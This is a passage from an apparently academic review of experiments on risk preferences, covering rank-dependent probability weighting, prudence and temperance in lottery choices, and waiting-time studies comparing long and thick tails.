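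Prices for two-outcome lotteries can't show that an outcome gets extra weight *because it is the worst*, as Bernheim and Sprenger demonstrate with Tversky and Kahneman's data. Some of the lotteries offer a 90% chance of $50 and otherwise nothing, so $50 is the better outcome. Others offer a 90% chance of $50 and otherwise $100, so $50 is the worse one. If each set of lotteries has its own utility curve, the $50 gets 74% of the weight when it is the better outcome and 66% when it is the worse. If both sets share one curve, the figures are 74% and 78%. Whether being the worse outcome raises or lowers the weight therefore depends on an assumption about utility, and a suitably shaped curve could eliminate the effect.

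### Birnbaum's branches

Lotteries with three outcomes allow sharper tests, and the psychologist Michael Birnbaum has run many of them. He calls each line of a lottery's description, a payoff and its probability, a branch. He usually gives two lotteries one identical branch and then changes only the payoff they share. In his configural-weight models, a branch's weight depends on its probability and on the rank of its payoff, and weight shifts from branches with higher payoffs to branches with lower ones. One version gives three equally likely branches weights in the ratio 3:2:1 from worst to best.

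In this invented example, a narrow lottery has equal chances of $30, $45 and a shared payoff, and a wide lottery has equal chances of $10, $80 and the same shared payoff. Utility is linear, and the last column uses Tversky and Kahneman's probability-weighting curve for gains.

| Shared payoff | Lottery | Value with weights 3 : 2 : 1 | Value with prospect theory weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Narrow | $18.5 | $21.4 |
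| $2 | Wide | $17.7 | $29.6 |
| $100 | Narrow | $46.7 | $56.2 |
| $100 | Wide | $48.3 | $52.6 |

An expected-utility maximiser ignores the shared payoff and never switches. Under Birnbaum's weights, people should switch from the narrow lottery to the wide one as the shared payoff rises from the worst outcome to the best. Under prospect theory's inverse-S weighting function, they should switch the other way. Birnbaum's participants mostly violated independence in the direction his model predicts.

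This result is a bigger problem for prospect theory than for the claim that worst cases get extra weight. The two sets of weights give the worst of three equally likely outcomes nearly the same weight, 50% and 49%, but disagree about whether the best outcome gets more weight than the middle one. The switch shows only that the ratio of the middle outcome's weight to the best's is larger than the ratio of the worst's to the middle's. The 50% comes from the fitted model as a whole, so it also depends on an assumption about utility.

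Birnbaum also found that the way a lottery is described affects people's choices. Consider an 85% chance of $100 and a 15% chance of $50, against a 95% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $7. The 15% chance of $50 can be split into two branches of 10% and 5%, and the 95% chance of $100 into two branches of 85% and 10%. The chance of each prize stays the same, but in Birnbaum's model splitting the lowest branch can make a lottery worse and splitting the highest can make it better, so the new description favors the lottery with the $7. In hypothetical choices, people respond differently to the two versions. Bernheim and Sprenger (2019), in *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, an earlier draft of their paper, did not find this effect when they paid participants for real decisions on similar lotteries. If the effect is real, the weight people give a bad outcome depends partly on how many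 branches it is split into.

### Does an outcome's weight change with its rank?

In the 1990s several researchers tested rank dependence by counting how often changing a payoff shared by both lotteries reversed people's preferences. Under the theory, reversals should occur only when the change alters the ranking of the payoffs. In 1994 Wakker, Erev and Weber found reversals in around 40% of cases whether or not the ranking changed, which seemed to count against the theory. Bernheim and Sprenger object that such counts are hard to interpret, because people make more mistakes when two lotteries are nearly tied and these designs don't keep the lotteries equally close to tied.

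Their own design measures trade-offs instead. For example, a lottery might pay $24 with probability 0.3, $23 with probability 0.4 and $18 with probability 0.3. If the $24 is raised to $29, the "equalizing reduction" is the amount by which the $18 must fall to make a person indifferent between the new lottery and the old one. This amount measures the weight on the $24 relative to the weight on the $18. For someone who cares only about the mean, it is $5, because the two outcomes are equally likely.

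Replacing the $23 with $30 in both lotteries moves the $24 from best outcome to middle without changing its probability. Under expected utility, the answer to the same question can't change, whatever the shape of the utility curve. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, it should fall from $3.22 to $1.67.

Bernheim and Sprenger ran this test with three sets of probabilities. The predictions below use the curve they fitted to the prices the same participants put on simple lotteries.

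| Probabilities of the changing payoff, $24 and $18 | Reduction when $24 is best | Reduction when $24 is middle | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | $9.02 | $9.28 | −22% | +3% |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | $4.31 | $4.34 | −46% | +1% |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | $2.63 | $2.56 | −35% | −3% |

None of the observed changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. But the participants did distort the stated probabilities. When Bernheim and Sprenger varied the probabilities and kept the ranks fixed, the answers implied a weighting curve about 19% flatter between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. The weights therefore seemed to depend on probability but not on rank. If so, a 10% chance of disaster gets extra weight because it is unlikely, and a 10% chance of a windfall gets the same extra weight.

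However, $18 is the worst outcome in every row of the table, so the experiment tests whether the best outcome gets special treatment but not whether the worst does.

In *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020) argued that the experiment had captured heuristics rather than preferences. The most obvious candidate is cancellation, in which people cross out the payoff that the two lotteries share and never notice its rank. The critics also objected that the stakes were low and that there were too many questions. Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022) responded in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice* with seven new versions of the experiment and 697 online participants. They had people draw from each distribution 18 times to get a feel for the probabilities, cut the number of decisions to nine in most versions, and multiplied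 the payoffs by up to 16 (the largest payoffs were hypothetical). To prevent cancellation, they added tasks in which the otherwise shared payoff differed by $1 between the lotteries. Participants responded to the $1 difference, and the overall results hardly changed.

They also lowered the changing payoff to $3, which made the $18 the middle outcome instead of the worst. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights and linear utility, the weight on the $18 should fall from 0.47 to 0.16, and the equalizing reduction should triple. Under a security-level rule that gives half the weight to the worst outcome, the reduction should more than quadruple. Across all seven versions, it rose from $4.34 to $4.47, or 3%. Changes in individual versions ranged from a fall of 5% to a rise of 18%. Participants gave the $18 about 15% more weight than the $24 when the $18 was the worst outcome, and still gave it 12%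 more when it wasn't.

Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, argues that changes of a few dollars are too small to engage people's real preferences, and that earlier studies that avoided this problem did find rank dependence. One of these, by Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg (2007), used differences of at least €20. Its main findings supported rank dependence, though some weights also changed when the ranks had not. Another, by Weber and Kirsner (1997), avoided cancellation by asking participants for prices. Wakker's objection to small changes has less force against the 2022 versions that raised the middle payoff by $20, with real money at stake for some participants, or by a hypothetical $80. In those versions, the reduction changed by −3% and +6% when the payoff that had been lowest no longer was. It still seems possible, though, that rank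 affects prices more than choices.

Wakker has a stronger argument against the alternative, in which weights depend on probability alone and not on rank. That view implies absurd values for some lotteries. He describes one with a hundred equally likely outcomes, one of them zero and the rest barely above 1. Rank-independent weights with standard parameters give it a value of 6.9, over six times the most it can pay.

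Bernheim and Sprenger had already found a problem of this kind when they split one outcome of a two-outcome lottery into two slightly different payoffs. Rank-independent weighting predicts that the lottery's price should jump, because two small probabilities together get more weight than one larger one, but the price dropped. They suggest that people dislike complexity and prefer lotteries with fewer outcomes, and they treat the certainty effect as a special case, since a sure thing has only one outcome. Wakker replies that a dislike of complexity does not remove the absurd valuations, and in 2024 he accused his opponents of "fallacies and miscitations".

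### The same patterns without risk

A more radical possibility is that these patterns have little to do with risk. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked people to value both lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for certain, which is worth $2.50 and has no bad outcome to fear. Participants still overvalued and undervalued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries, often just as strongly, and those who did so more with mirrors also did so more with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of the behavior behind prospect theory comes from mistakes in valuing something complicated.

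Critics re-analysed his data, and the blog Data Colada presented their case to a wider audience. The critics pointed out that 75% of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. This group's answers were very noisy: they chose plainly inferior options at 5 to 10 times the rate in earlier studies. This group also accounted for the match between lotteries and mirrors. The participants who had understood the instructions mostly valued the mirrors correctly. According to the critics, many participants had confused the mirrors with lotteries.

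Oprea answered that some of the criticism refutes claims he does not make. In a shorter response, *Reply to Data Colada*, he added that it is "not quite right" to say his paper rejects prospect theory, because the theory has always described behavior without a settled view of what explains it. Another commentator accepts the finding but not the inference, since a pattern that also appears in riskless tasks is still present in risky ones.

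The critics' point about comprehension is serious, and it makes the strong similarity between mirrors and lotteries hard to take at face value. But it doesn't show that the prices reflect fear. Even among Tversky and Kahneman's graduate students, answers to repeated lotteries correlated at only 0.55. When people are unsure what something is worth, their answers may drift towards the middle of the scale. Someone whose answers drift this way will underprice a 90% chance of $25 and overprice a 10% chance, and so will appear to overweight both rare bad outcomes and rare good ones.

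### Even odds

Coin flips help to separate noise from a real concern with the worst outcome, because a drift towards the middle should not matter when the odds are already even. Bernheim and Sprenger's participants valued a coin flip between $25 and nothing at $10.72, $1.78 less than its mean payoff. All 25 of Tversky and Kahneman's students gave the worse of two equally likely gains more than half the weight, but all 25 also gave the worse of two equally likely losses *less* than half. In both cases the outcome closer to zero, which in most of these lotteries was zero itself, got the larger weight. A general fear of worst cases would have given the worse outcome more than half the weight for losses too.

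Birnbaum's experiments are the best evidence from stated probabilities that the worst outcome gets extra weight for being the worst. They offer no sure option, so a taste for certainty can't explain the results, and a simple drift in prices can't explain a systematic switch between lotteries. However, estimating the size of the extra weight from these experiments requires a fitted model. The 2022 rank experiment relies much less on assumptions about utility, and it found almost no extra weight. But neither it nor the 2020 study changed whether an outcome with a probability below 20% was the worst one. Their method could test whether a rare disaster gets more weight than an equally rare windfall, but it has not yet been used for that.

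## Choices between lotteries matched on mean and variance

Experimenters can also look for a dislike of the downside tail without estimating decision weights. They offer pairs like A and B, with the same mean and variance but different skewness, and record which lottery people take. Most researchers now build their pairs with risk apportionment, a method that the economists Louis Eeckhoudt and Harris Schlesinger published in 2006. Lotteries E and F came from a task of this kind, in which people decide where they would rather face a gamble they can't avoid.

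### Placing one gamble

Suppose a coin flip will pay a person $20 or $40. In one of those two cases, they must also take a second coin flip that wins or loses $10. Before either flip, they choose which case that will be.

- Lottery G (gamble taken in the $20 case) pays $10 with probability 1/4, $30 with probability 1/4 and $40 with probability 1/2.
- Lottery H (gamble taken in the $40 case) pays $20 with probability 1/2, $30 with probability 1/4 and $50 with probability 1/4.

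This pair comes from an experiment in Deck and Schlesinger's *Consistency of Higher Order Risk Preferences* (2012). Both lotteries have a mean of $30, a variance of 150 and a kurtosis of 2, but G has a skewness of −0.82 and H has a skewness of +0.82. A prudent person avoids the downside skew by choosing H.

In 1980, Menezes, Geiss and Tressler defined this kind of difference as an increase in downside risk, in which spread moves from the top of a distribution to the bottom while the mean and variance stay the same. H can be turned into G in two steps. Splitting the 1/2 chance of $20 into equal chances of $10 and $30 adds 50 to the variance, and merging H's original $30 and $50 into a 1/2 chance of $40 subtracts 50. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger showed that always placing the gamble as in H amounts to disliking every such increase. Deck and Schlesinger point out that lower skewness alone does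 not guarantee more downside risk in this sense.

Choosing H is consistent with expected utility. Under logarithmic utility of the payoffs, adding the $10 gamble lowers expected utility about four and a half times as much at $20 as at $40, so G is worth a sure $26.32 and H a sure $27.83.

H has the same weakness as F, though, because it pays only $20 half the time, while G pays at least $30 three quarters of the time. H also has the higher best payoff, as the prudent option does in every task of this type. Someone who looked only at the best payoff would therefore make the same choices as someone who looked only at the worst.

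### Placing two gambles

For temperance, the person starts with $40 whichever way the first coin lands and must assign two independent gambles to its outcomes. Each gamble wins or loses $10. The person can choose to face one gamble if the coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails, or to face both on the same side and neither on the other.

- Lottery J (gambles apart) pays $30 or $50 with equal probability.
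- Lottery K (gambles together) pays $20 with probability 1/8, $40 with probability 3/4 and $60 with probability 1/8.

Lotteries J and K both have a mean of $40, a variance of 100 and no skew. Kurtosis is 1 for J and 4 for K, and a temperate person chooses J.

These tasks are a better test of whether people give the worst outcome extra weight, because J has the higher worst payoff and K has the higher best payoff. If people did give it extra weight, they should show a clear preference for J, the temperate choice. Expected utility predicts only a weak preference for J. Under logarithmic utility, J is worth $38.73 and K is worth $38.59. Random error could easily hide that 14-cent gap, whereas the gap between G and H is $1.51.

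### What people choose

Prudence is common. In two early experiments, 61% of choices were prudent in Deck and Schlesinger's and 65% in Ebert and Wiesen's. In their 2012 paper, Deck and Schlesinger gave 57 University of Arkansas students 38 pairs of lotteries and paid them for one of their choices. The students chose the prudent option far more often than chance would predict. Temperance was much weaker, with only about 52% of choices temperate (an average of 3.33 intemperate choices out of 7). Some students seemed clearly temperate or clearly intemperate, while others may have been choosing at random.

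Noussair, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2014) gave similar tasks to Dutch adults, many of them online, and also found prudence more often than temperance. They linked both traits to the participants' financial decisions. A 2018 review by Trautmann and van de Kuilen concluded that adults are, in the aggregate, risk averse, prudent and temperate. Temperance is the least secure of these findings, since at least two experiments have found mild intemperance.

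People who like risk tend to be prudent too. In Deck and Schlesinger's explanation, a risk-averse person regards the $10 gamble as bad and prefers to combine it with the good payoff of $40, while a risk lover regards it as good and may also place it at $40, to combine good with good. The two types should then disagree about temperance, because the risk lover wants both gambles together. The Arkansas data fit this prediction, since risk lovers and risk averters made similar choices on the prudence tasks but different ones on the temperance tasks. Across students, risk-averse choices had a correlation of −0.01 with prudent choices and 0.47 with temperate choices. A choice of H is therefore poor evidence of fear, because people who enjoy gambling also make it.

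Like A and B, the options in prudence tasks differ in skewness, so, as Deck and Schlesinger acknowledge, the tasks can't separate a dislike of downside risk from a simple preference about moments. They also included seven pairs that, like lotteries C and D, were matched on all four moments. The students showed only a very slight tendency to choose the options that correspond to D. This near-null result is the most direct evidence so far on whether people respond to differences in the tails that the four moments don't capture. But the test was weak, because each option consisted of several lotteries nested inside one another, and many students may have given up on working them out.

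### What people charge for each kind of risk

A choice between two lotteries shows which one a person prefers, but not how strongly. To measure strength, Ebert and Wiesen (2010), in *Joint measurement of risk aversion, prudence and temperance*, added a sure payment to the riskier lottery in each pair and raised it until participants switched. They tested 127 students in Bonn and analysed data from 119. On average, the students demanded €1.68 to accept more downside risk, €1.23 to accept more variance and €0.89 to accept more kurtosis.

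These kinds of risk have no common unit, so the amounts depend on how much of each risk the lotteries contained. A fairer test is whether a theory can produce all three amounts at once. The table compares the students' average demands in three of the six tasks with the demands that several rules imply for the same lotteries. The last three rules use linear utility and treat all payoffs as gains.

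| | More variance | More downside risk | More kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' average demand | €1.23 | €1.84 | €0.99 |
| Logarithmic utility | €1.37 | €0.43 | €0.11 |
| Utility with relative risk aversion of 3 | €3.25 | €1.88 | €0.81 |
| Pessimistic weights, q³ | €3.75 | €0.94 | −€0.33 |
| Mean and security level, half each | €2.50 | €2.50 | €1.75 |
| Prospect theory weights, 0.61 | €0.79 | €2.22 | €0.22 |

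Logarithmic utility gets the price of variance about right, but it implies less than a quarter of what the students demanded for downside risk. A more sharply curved utility function gets the price of downside risk right but makes the price of variance far too high. Pessimistic probability weights have the same problem. Only the inverse-S weights rank downside risk first, variance second and kurtosis third, as the students did. The published version, *Joint measurement of risk aversion, prudence, and temperance* (2014), similarly concludes that prospect theory can predict the pattern and that commonly used utility functions cannot.

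This is some evidence for the strongest version of the claim, that bad outcomes get more weight than a plausible utility curve can explain. The inverse-S weights imply €2.22 for downside risk. About €1.80 of that comes from weight shifted from the middle payoff to the worst one, and about €0.40 from weight shifted to the best. However, this split is inferred from the fitted curve, not from separate choices the students made about each tail.

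The amounts students demanded depended partly on the list of payments they were shown. When Ebert and Wiesen raised every payment on the list by €2, the average demand across all tasks rose from €1.08 to €1.62. The three risks ranked in the same order with either list.

Their prudence tasks also let us compare a more likely bad outcome with a more extreme one. In one task, the riskier lottery had a 25% chance of paying €8, before any added payment, and the prudent alternative had a 25% chance of €13. In another, the riskier lottery had a 10% chance of only €1 and the alternative had a 10% chance of €6. Logarithmic utility implies that people would demand a much larger added payment in the second task (€1.18 against €0.43), because utility falls so much between €6 and €1. The students demanded slightly less (€1.69 against €1.84), although the difference was not significant. The inverse-S weights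 also imply a smaller demand in the second task (€1.46 against €2.22). The severity of the bad outcome seems to have mattered less to these students than expected utility would suggest.

### Rare disasters against rare windfalls

In 2015 a different design put the two tails side by side. Comeig, Holt and Jaramillo-Gutiérrez (2015), in *Dealing with Risk*, asked 64 students at the University of Virginia to choose between a riskier and a safer lottery in ten pairs. In nine of them, the riskier lottery was worth about 80 cents more on average. These are two of the pairs:

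| | Riskier option | Safer option | Chose riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downside risk | 10% chance of $0.25, otherwise $6.64 | 10% chance of $2.75, otherwise $5.47 | 39% |
| Upside risk | 10% chance of $25.00, otherwise $3.89 | 10% chance of $6.00, otherwise $5.11 | 77% |

Across all the unbalanced pairs, students took the riskier option 44% of the time when the risk was on the downside and 87% of the time when it was on the upside. Multiplying the payoffs by five lowered the downside figure to 33% and left the upside figure almost unchanged. Most students (51 of the 64) took the riskier option more often with upside risk.

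A mean–variance model can't explain the choices in the two pairs above, even though the options within each pair differ in both mean and variance. For the same gain in the mean, the riskier option adds about 40 to the variance in the upside pair and only 3 in the downside pair. Anyone who trades mean against variance and accepts the upside risk should therefore accept the downside risk too, but many students accepted the upside risk and rejected the downside risk.

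Comeig and colleagues also picked out three pairs that a person with constant relative risk aversion over the payoffs should treat almost identically. Men took the riskier option 94% of the time in the upside pair and 59% and 44% of the time in the two downside pairs. For women, the figures were 75%, 41% and 34%. Comeig and colleagues fitted a model to the whole experiment. Its inverse-S weighting curve has a parameter of about 0.66, close to Tversky and Kahneman's 0.61, and gives extra weight to both tails. A worst outcome with probability 0.1 gets a weight of about 25%, while a best outcome with the same probability gets about 18%.

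The gender difference was narrower than earlier work had suggested. With downside risk and low stakes, men took the riskier option 52% of the time and women 37%, but this gap was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), and there was no significant gap with high stakes or upside risk. The fitted weighting curves were almost the same for both sexes, and the women's greater caution came from a more sharply curved utility function. In a separate experiment, Ebert and Wiesen found that women demanded more money than men for every kind of risk, including €1.88 against €1.49 for downside risk, but Deck and Schlesinger found no significant gender differences.

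Comeig and colleagues ran a follow-up because paying students for one randomly chosen decision from each set of ten might have distorted their answers. This time, 64 other students made just one downside choice and one upside choice, both for real money. Of the 33 who took the risk in only one of the two choices, 31 took it on the upside and avoided it on the downside.

### When the outcomes are losses

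If people gave the worst outcome extra weight simply because it was the worst, they should be prudent about losses as well. Bleichrodt and van Bruggen (2018), in *Reflection for higher order risk preferences*, tested this with 122 participants. Each received €15 in an envelope on arrival, then made some choices that could only add to this money and others that could only reduce it. Everyone made the loss choices and one of two sets of gain choices.

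| Share of choices | Risk averse | Prudent | Temperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains, 50-50 lotteries | 83% | 56% | 40% |
| Gains, smaller probabilities | 87% | 66% | 45% |
| Losses, 50-50 lotteries | 48% | 40% | 70% |

Prudence and temperance both reversed for losses. In one loss task, the prudent option loses €9 with probability 1/2, €10 with probability 1/4 and €2 with probability 1/4. The imprudent option loses €6 with probability 1/2, €5 with probability 1/4 and €13 with probability 1/4. In tasks like this, most choices went to the imprudent option, which has the largest possible loss but usually loses less. These participants seem to have minded a likely large loss more than an unlikely larger one. But in the temperance tasks they tended to avoid the largest possible loss, so no single attitude to the worst case explains both results.

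The results also count against the idea that people consistently combine good with bad or good with good. If they did, everyone would be prudent, and risk-averse people would be temperate. But participants facing gains were strongly risk averse and mildly intemperate, and risk aversion did not predict temperance in any of the three conditions.

The reversal is not yet established, because two earlier studies that presented outcomes as losses did not find it. Bleichrodt and van Bruggen argue that those studies did not directly control the reference point from which people judge gains and losses. Their own participants became far less risk averse when facing losses, which suggests that these participants did see the outcomes as losses.

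### Prudence and behaviour outside the laboratory

Noussair and his co-authors looked only at financial decisions. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, connected prudence and temperance with a much wider range of everyday behaviour. They tested 658 pupils, nearly all aged between 10 and 18, in four German schools. Because apportionment tasks can confuse adolescents, Schneider and Sutter used a simpler method.

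Each pupil first chose between 70 "taler" for sure and a coin flip for 140 or nothing, where taler were tokens exchangeable for euros. The sure amount then went down if the pupil had taken it and up if not. From three such choices, the researchers estimated the sure amount that the pupil valued as much as the coin flip. If that was 60, the next coin flips were for 60 or nothing and for 140 or 60. Eighteen choices produced six of these amounts. Under expected utility, each one marks a point on the pupil's utility curve, because an amount as good as an even chance of two payoffs has a utility halfway between theirs. Schneider and Sutter fitted a smooth curve through the points, designed to discount inconsistent answers, and calculated risk aversion, prudence and temperance from its second, third and fourth derivatives. As a check, they also gave the pupils three ordinary prudence tasks, and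 the results agreed in direction with the new measure.

By these measures, 70% of the pupils were risk averse, 67% prudent and 57% temperate. Girls scored higher on all three, and age made no difference. The pupils also answered a questionnaire about their habits. The next table shows how much each behaviour changes, in standard deviations, with a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait, after controlling for age, gender, cognitive ability, impatience and family background. Standard errors are in brackets.

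| Behaviour | Risk aversion | Prudence | Temperance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhealthy behaviour | 0.02 (0.09) | −0.14 (0.03) | −0.01 (0.05) |
| Addictive behaviour | 0.01 (0.09) | −0.15 (0.03) | 0.00 (0.05) |
| Smartphone addiction | −0.02 (0.09) | −0.16 (0.03) | 0.02 (0.05) |
| Saving | 0.10 (0.11) | 0.06 (0.03) | 0.09 (0.04) |
| Risky investment | −0.07 (0.07) | −0.05 (0.04) | −0.03 (0.02) |
| Buying insurance | −0.02 (0.04) | −0.02 (0.02) | 0.00 (0.05) |

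More prudent pupils drank and smoked less and were less attached to their phones, while risk aversion had no detectable relation to any of the health measures. On their own, the estimates for risk aversion are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of prudence. But a cruder measure of risk aversion, taken from a single coin flip, gives more precise estimates that are also close to zero (−0.04 for smartphone addiction, with a standard error of 0.04). So prudence is probably more strongly related to health than risk aversion is. The difference is less clear for money, where prudence and temperance both had modest links with saving, and only temperance was related to risky investment.

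More risk-averse pupils, however, made more effort to prevent distant problems, behaved in more environmentally friendly ways and were less keen on competitive pay. More prudent pupils made less effort to prevent problems on the same day, for example by packing food for a journey. This agrees with a theoretical model in which prudent people would rather keep their resources to face a risk than spend them on reducing its probability.

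Schneider and Sutter think laboratory measures of risk aversion often fail to predict behaviour partly because researchers neglect prudence. The usual survey question about willingness to take risks predicts behaviour better, and they found that answers to it reflect prudence and temperance as well as risk aversion.

The associations are small and based on pupils' self-reports. They are also weak evidence on whether people give extra weight to rare disasters. The pupils chose only between sure amounts and coin flips, and the prudence measure is a property of a utility curve, so a prudent pupil could be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Schneider and Sutter report that allowing for distorted probabilities did not change their main results. Neither prudence nor the other two traits predicted whether pupils bought insurance for a bicycle or phone, the behaviour in the questionnaire most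 directly concerned with protection against a bad outcome.

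## Waiting times with matched moments and different tails

The experiments described so far paid people in money. Waiting times provide a different test because an experimenter can make people sit through the wait they draw. Since longer waits are worse, a right-skewed distribution of waiting times has a tail of bad outcomes.

Kagan and colleagues ran their main studies online with 1,114 people in the United States. Participants chose between waits, and at the end a computer picked one of their choices at random. They then had to wait for the time the computer drew, and were paid only if they finished. Attention checks kept them at the screen.

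### What people charge for a wait

In Study 1, 316 participants chose between $1 after one minute and a larger sum after a longer wait. On average they wanted $1.79 to wait exactly five minutes and $2.26 to wait exactly ten. They also wanted more when the wait was more uncertain. At a mean of ten minutes, raising the standard deviation from one minute to five increased the amount they wanted by about 19 cents.

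These prices are hard to reconcile with expected utility. Participants charged 79 cents more to wait five minutes than to wait one, or about 20 cents per extra minute, but only about 9 cents a minute for the next five. If people mind each later minute less, an expected-utility maximiser would rather gamble on a short or a long wait than take the average for certain. Participants instead charged extra for the gamble. Extra weight on the longer waits would explain this, but so would a dislike of uncertainty. The effect was also small for the simplest gamble. Participants charged only 4 cents more for an equal chance of four or six minutes than for a sure five, a difference that could easily be random.

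Each participant saw waits drawn from one type of distribution. Some faced two equally likely waits, some a uniform distribution (every length within a range is equally likely) and some an exponential one, which has a long right tail. With mean and variance equal, people charged least for the two-point waits and about 15 cents more for the uniform ones. A two-point wait puts half its probability on the longest possible time, so this result fits poorly with the paper's later conclusion that people avoid such spikes. Kagan and colleagues suggest that people like simple options.

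### One moment at a time

Study 2A replaced the prices with direct choices between two waits, both paying $6. The 156 participants saw each distribution as a table and a histogram. Every wait lasted an odd number of minutes from 1 to 17, and each distribution had a mean of 9 minutes. In nine of the choices, the two options differed in only one of variance, skewness and kurtosis. Kagan and colleagues expected people to prefer lower variance, symmetry and lower kurtosis.

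| What differed | Share choosing the expected option, in three pairs |
|---|---|
| Variance | 41%, 41%, 42% |
| Skewness | 34%, 64%, 67% |
| Kurtosis | 49%, 36%, 34% |

Most participants chose the higher-variance option each time, and the higher-kurtosis option in two pairs out of three. In the last kurtosis pair, one option had an 18% chance of a 17-minute wait and a 14% chance of a 15-minute wait, while the other had a 5.5% chance of 17 minutes and a 39% chance of 15. Two thirds of participants chose the first option, even though it made the longest wait more than three times as likely. Anyone who wanted above all to avoid the worst case would have chosen the second. However, both distributions were symmetric, so the first option also made a one-minute wait more than three times as likely, and participants may have chosen it for that reason.

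The aversion to all four moments in the July 2024 draft by Kagan and colleagues came from a different set of distributions. With those distributions, people disliked kurtosis even more than skewness, and a model with only the mean and kurtosis fitted better than one with the mean and variance. A coefficient whose sign depends on the choice of distributions probably reflects some other feature of their shape.

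### A long tail against a spike

Study 2B looked for that something else with 165 new participants. Its best-known result comes from three pairs that set a long, thin tail against a "thick" one with a spike near the maximum. These are the two waits in the first pair, here called T (thick) and L (long), with summary numbers worked out from the probabilities in the paper's appendix:

| | Wait T | Wait L |
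|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 minutes | 45.5% | 37% |
| 7 to 11 minutes | 17.5% | 34% |
| 13 or 15 minutes | 8% | 14.5% |
| 17 minutes | 29% | 5% |
| 19 to 25 minutes | – | 9.5% |
| Mean | 9.00 | 8.99 |
| Standard deviation | 6.00 | 6.04 |
| Skewness | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Kurtosis | 1.45 | 2.57 |
| 80th percentile | 17 | 15 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 17.0 | 18.4 |
| CVaR, worst 40% | 15.9 | 15.2 |

CVaR is the average within a stated worst share of cases. For the worst fifth, T's CVaR is 17 minutes, because all of those waits last 17 minutes. L's worst fifth consists of the 9.5% of waits above 17 minutes, the 5% at 17 and another 5.5% at 15, so its CVaR is 18.4 minutes.

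Eighty-four percent of participants chose L. In the other two pairs, 82% and 76% chose the option with the long tail, and 59% chose it all three times. Those who chose the long tail accepted a small chance of waiting up to 25 minutes to avoid a large chance of waiting 17.

This is evidence against theories that give rare disasters extra weight. If every minute of waiting is equally bad, the weighting curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to losses makes T equivalent to a wait of 8.5 minutes and L to one of 8.9, because the curve inflates the small probabilities of L's longest waits. Their theory therefore predicts a preference for T, as does a security-level rule, which gives extra weight to the single worst outcome.

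Kagan and colleagues conclude that people dislike having a large chance of the worst case. But another part of Study 2B doesn't fit this. Participants chose between these two waits, which have almost the same mean and the same variance and kurtosis:

- a 62.5% chance of 7 minutes, a 26.5% chance of 17 and an 11% chance of 1
- a 62.5% chance of 11 minutes, an 11% chance of 17 and a 26.5% chance of 1.

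The wait that usually lasts 7 minutes is also far more likely than the alternative to last the maximum time, but 61% chose it. In two similar pairs, 51% and 52% chose the wait with the likelier maximum. So a likely worst case put people off strongly in some pairs and not at all in others. Perhaps people also considered the most likely outcome or compared the middles of the distributions.

### Were skewness and kurtosis held fixed?

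The paper's abstract reports a preference for long tails "even when controlling for mean, variance, and higher moments", but the decisive pairs controlled only for mean and variance. The long-tailed distribution had more skewness and kurtosis in every pair. Its kurtosis was 2.57 against 1.45 in the first pair, 3.65 against 1.43 in the second and 2.09 against 1.14 in the third.

The choices between long and thick tails therefore can't show that people respond to something beyond all four moments. A person who liked kurtosis and right skew in waiting times would also have chosen the long tail. Those preferences would be odd, but Study 2A did seem to find a preference for kurtosis.

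Two other pairs in Study 2B nearly match on all four moments. In each pair, participants chose between a wait with three possible lengths and one with nine. 58% preferred the nine-length wait in one pair and the three-length wait in the other. The tails in these pairs hardly differ (in one pair, the chance of waiting 15 minutes or more is 33% for one wait and 32.5% for the other), so they are also a weak test.

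Kagan and colleagues also give no numerical definition of "long" and "thick", and they apply both labels to the same distribution, which has a 24% chance of a 15-minute wait and a 6.5% chance of a 17-minute wait. In Study 2A, where 66% of participants preferred this distribution to a symmetric one, they describe its right tail as long. In Study 2B, where 82% turned it down, they call it thick-tailed. Whether a tail seems thick apparently depends on the distribution it is compared with.

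### A model in which a higher CVaR is better

The statistical case for tails over moments rests on a model fitted to the pooled choices of 540 people from Studies 2A and 2B and a follow-up study. Kagan and colleagues compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit, penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. Their preferred model scores 6112 and the four-moment model 6163. Leaving out the money on offer and some minor controls, it values a wait as

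−0.540 × mean − 0.214 × 80th percentile + 0.331 × CVaR,

where CVaR covers the worst 20%. The plus sign is the surprise. Given the mean and the 80th percentile, a *higher* average in the worst fifth makes a wait more attractive.

L's 80th percentile is two minutes lower than T's, which adds 0.43 to L's value under the model's coefficients. Its CVaR is 1.4 minutes higher, which adds another 0.46. More than half of L's advantage in the model therefore comes from its worst fifth of waits being longer on average.

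The positive coefficient on CVaR can't mean that people like extreme delays. Changing L's 1% chance of a 25-minute wait to a 1% chance of a 45-minute wait raises the mean by 0.2 minutes and CVaR by 1 minute, and leaves the 80th percentile unchanged. Under the model, this adds about 0.22 to the wait's value, so making the longest wait longer counts as an improvement. That violates stochastic dominance, and surely no participant would agree to the change. The coefficient reflects the distributions in these studies, where a high CVaR went with probability spread thinly over many values.

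Kagan and colleagues explain the sign in the body of the paper, but their abstract is harder to defend. It reports that the CVaR models used in portfolio theory "predict these choices well". Investors in those models try to *reduce* the average loss in the tail. Someone who did the same with waits, using the worst 20% of cases, would pick the thick tail in all three pairs, whereas at least three quarters of participants chose the long tail. The ordinary rule predicts their choices only if the tail is defined very broadly. Over the worst 40% of cases, which include quite ordinary bad luck, the long tail has the lower average wait in every pair.

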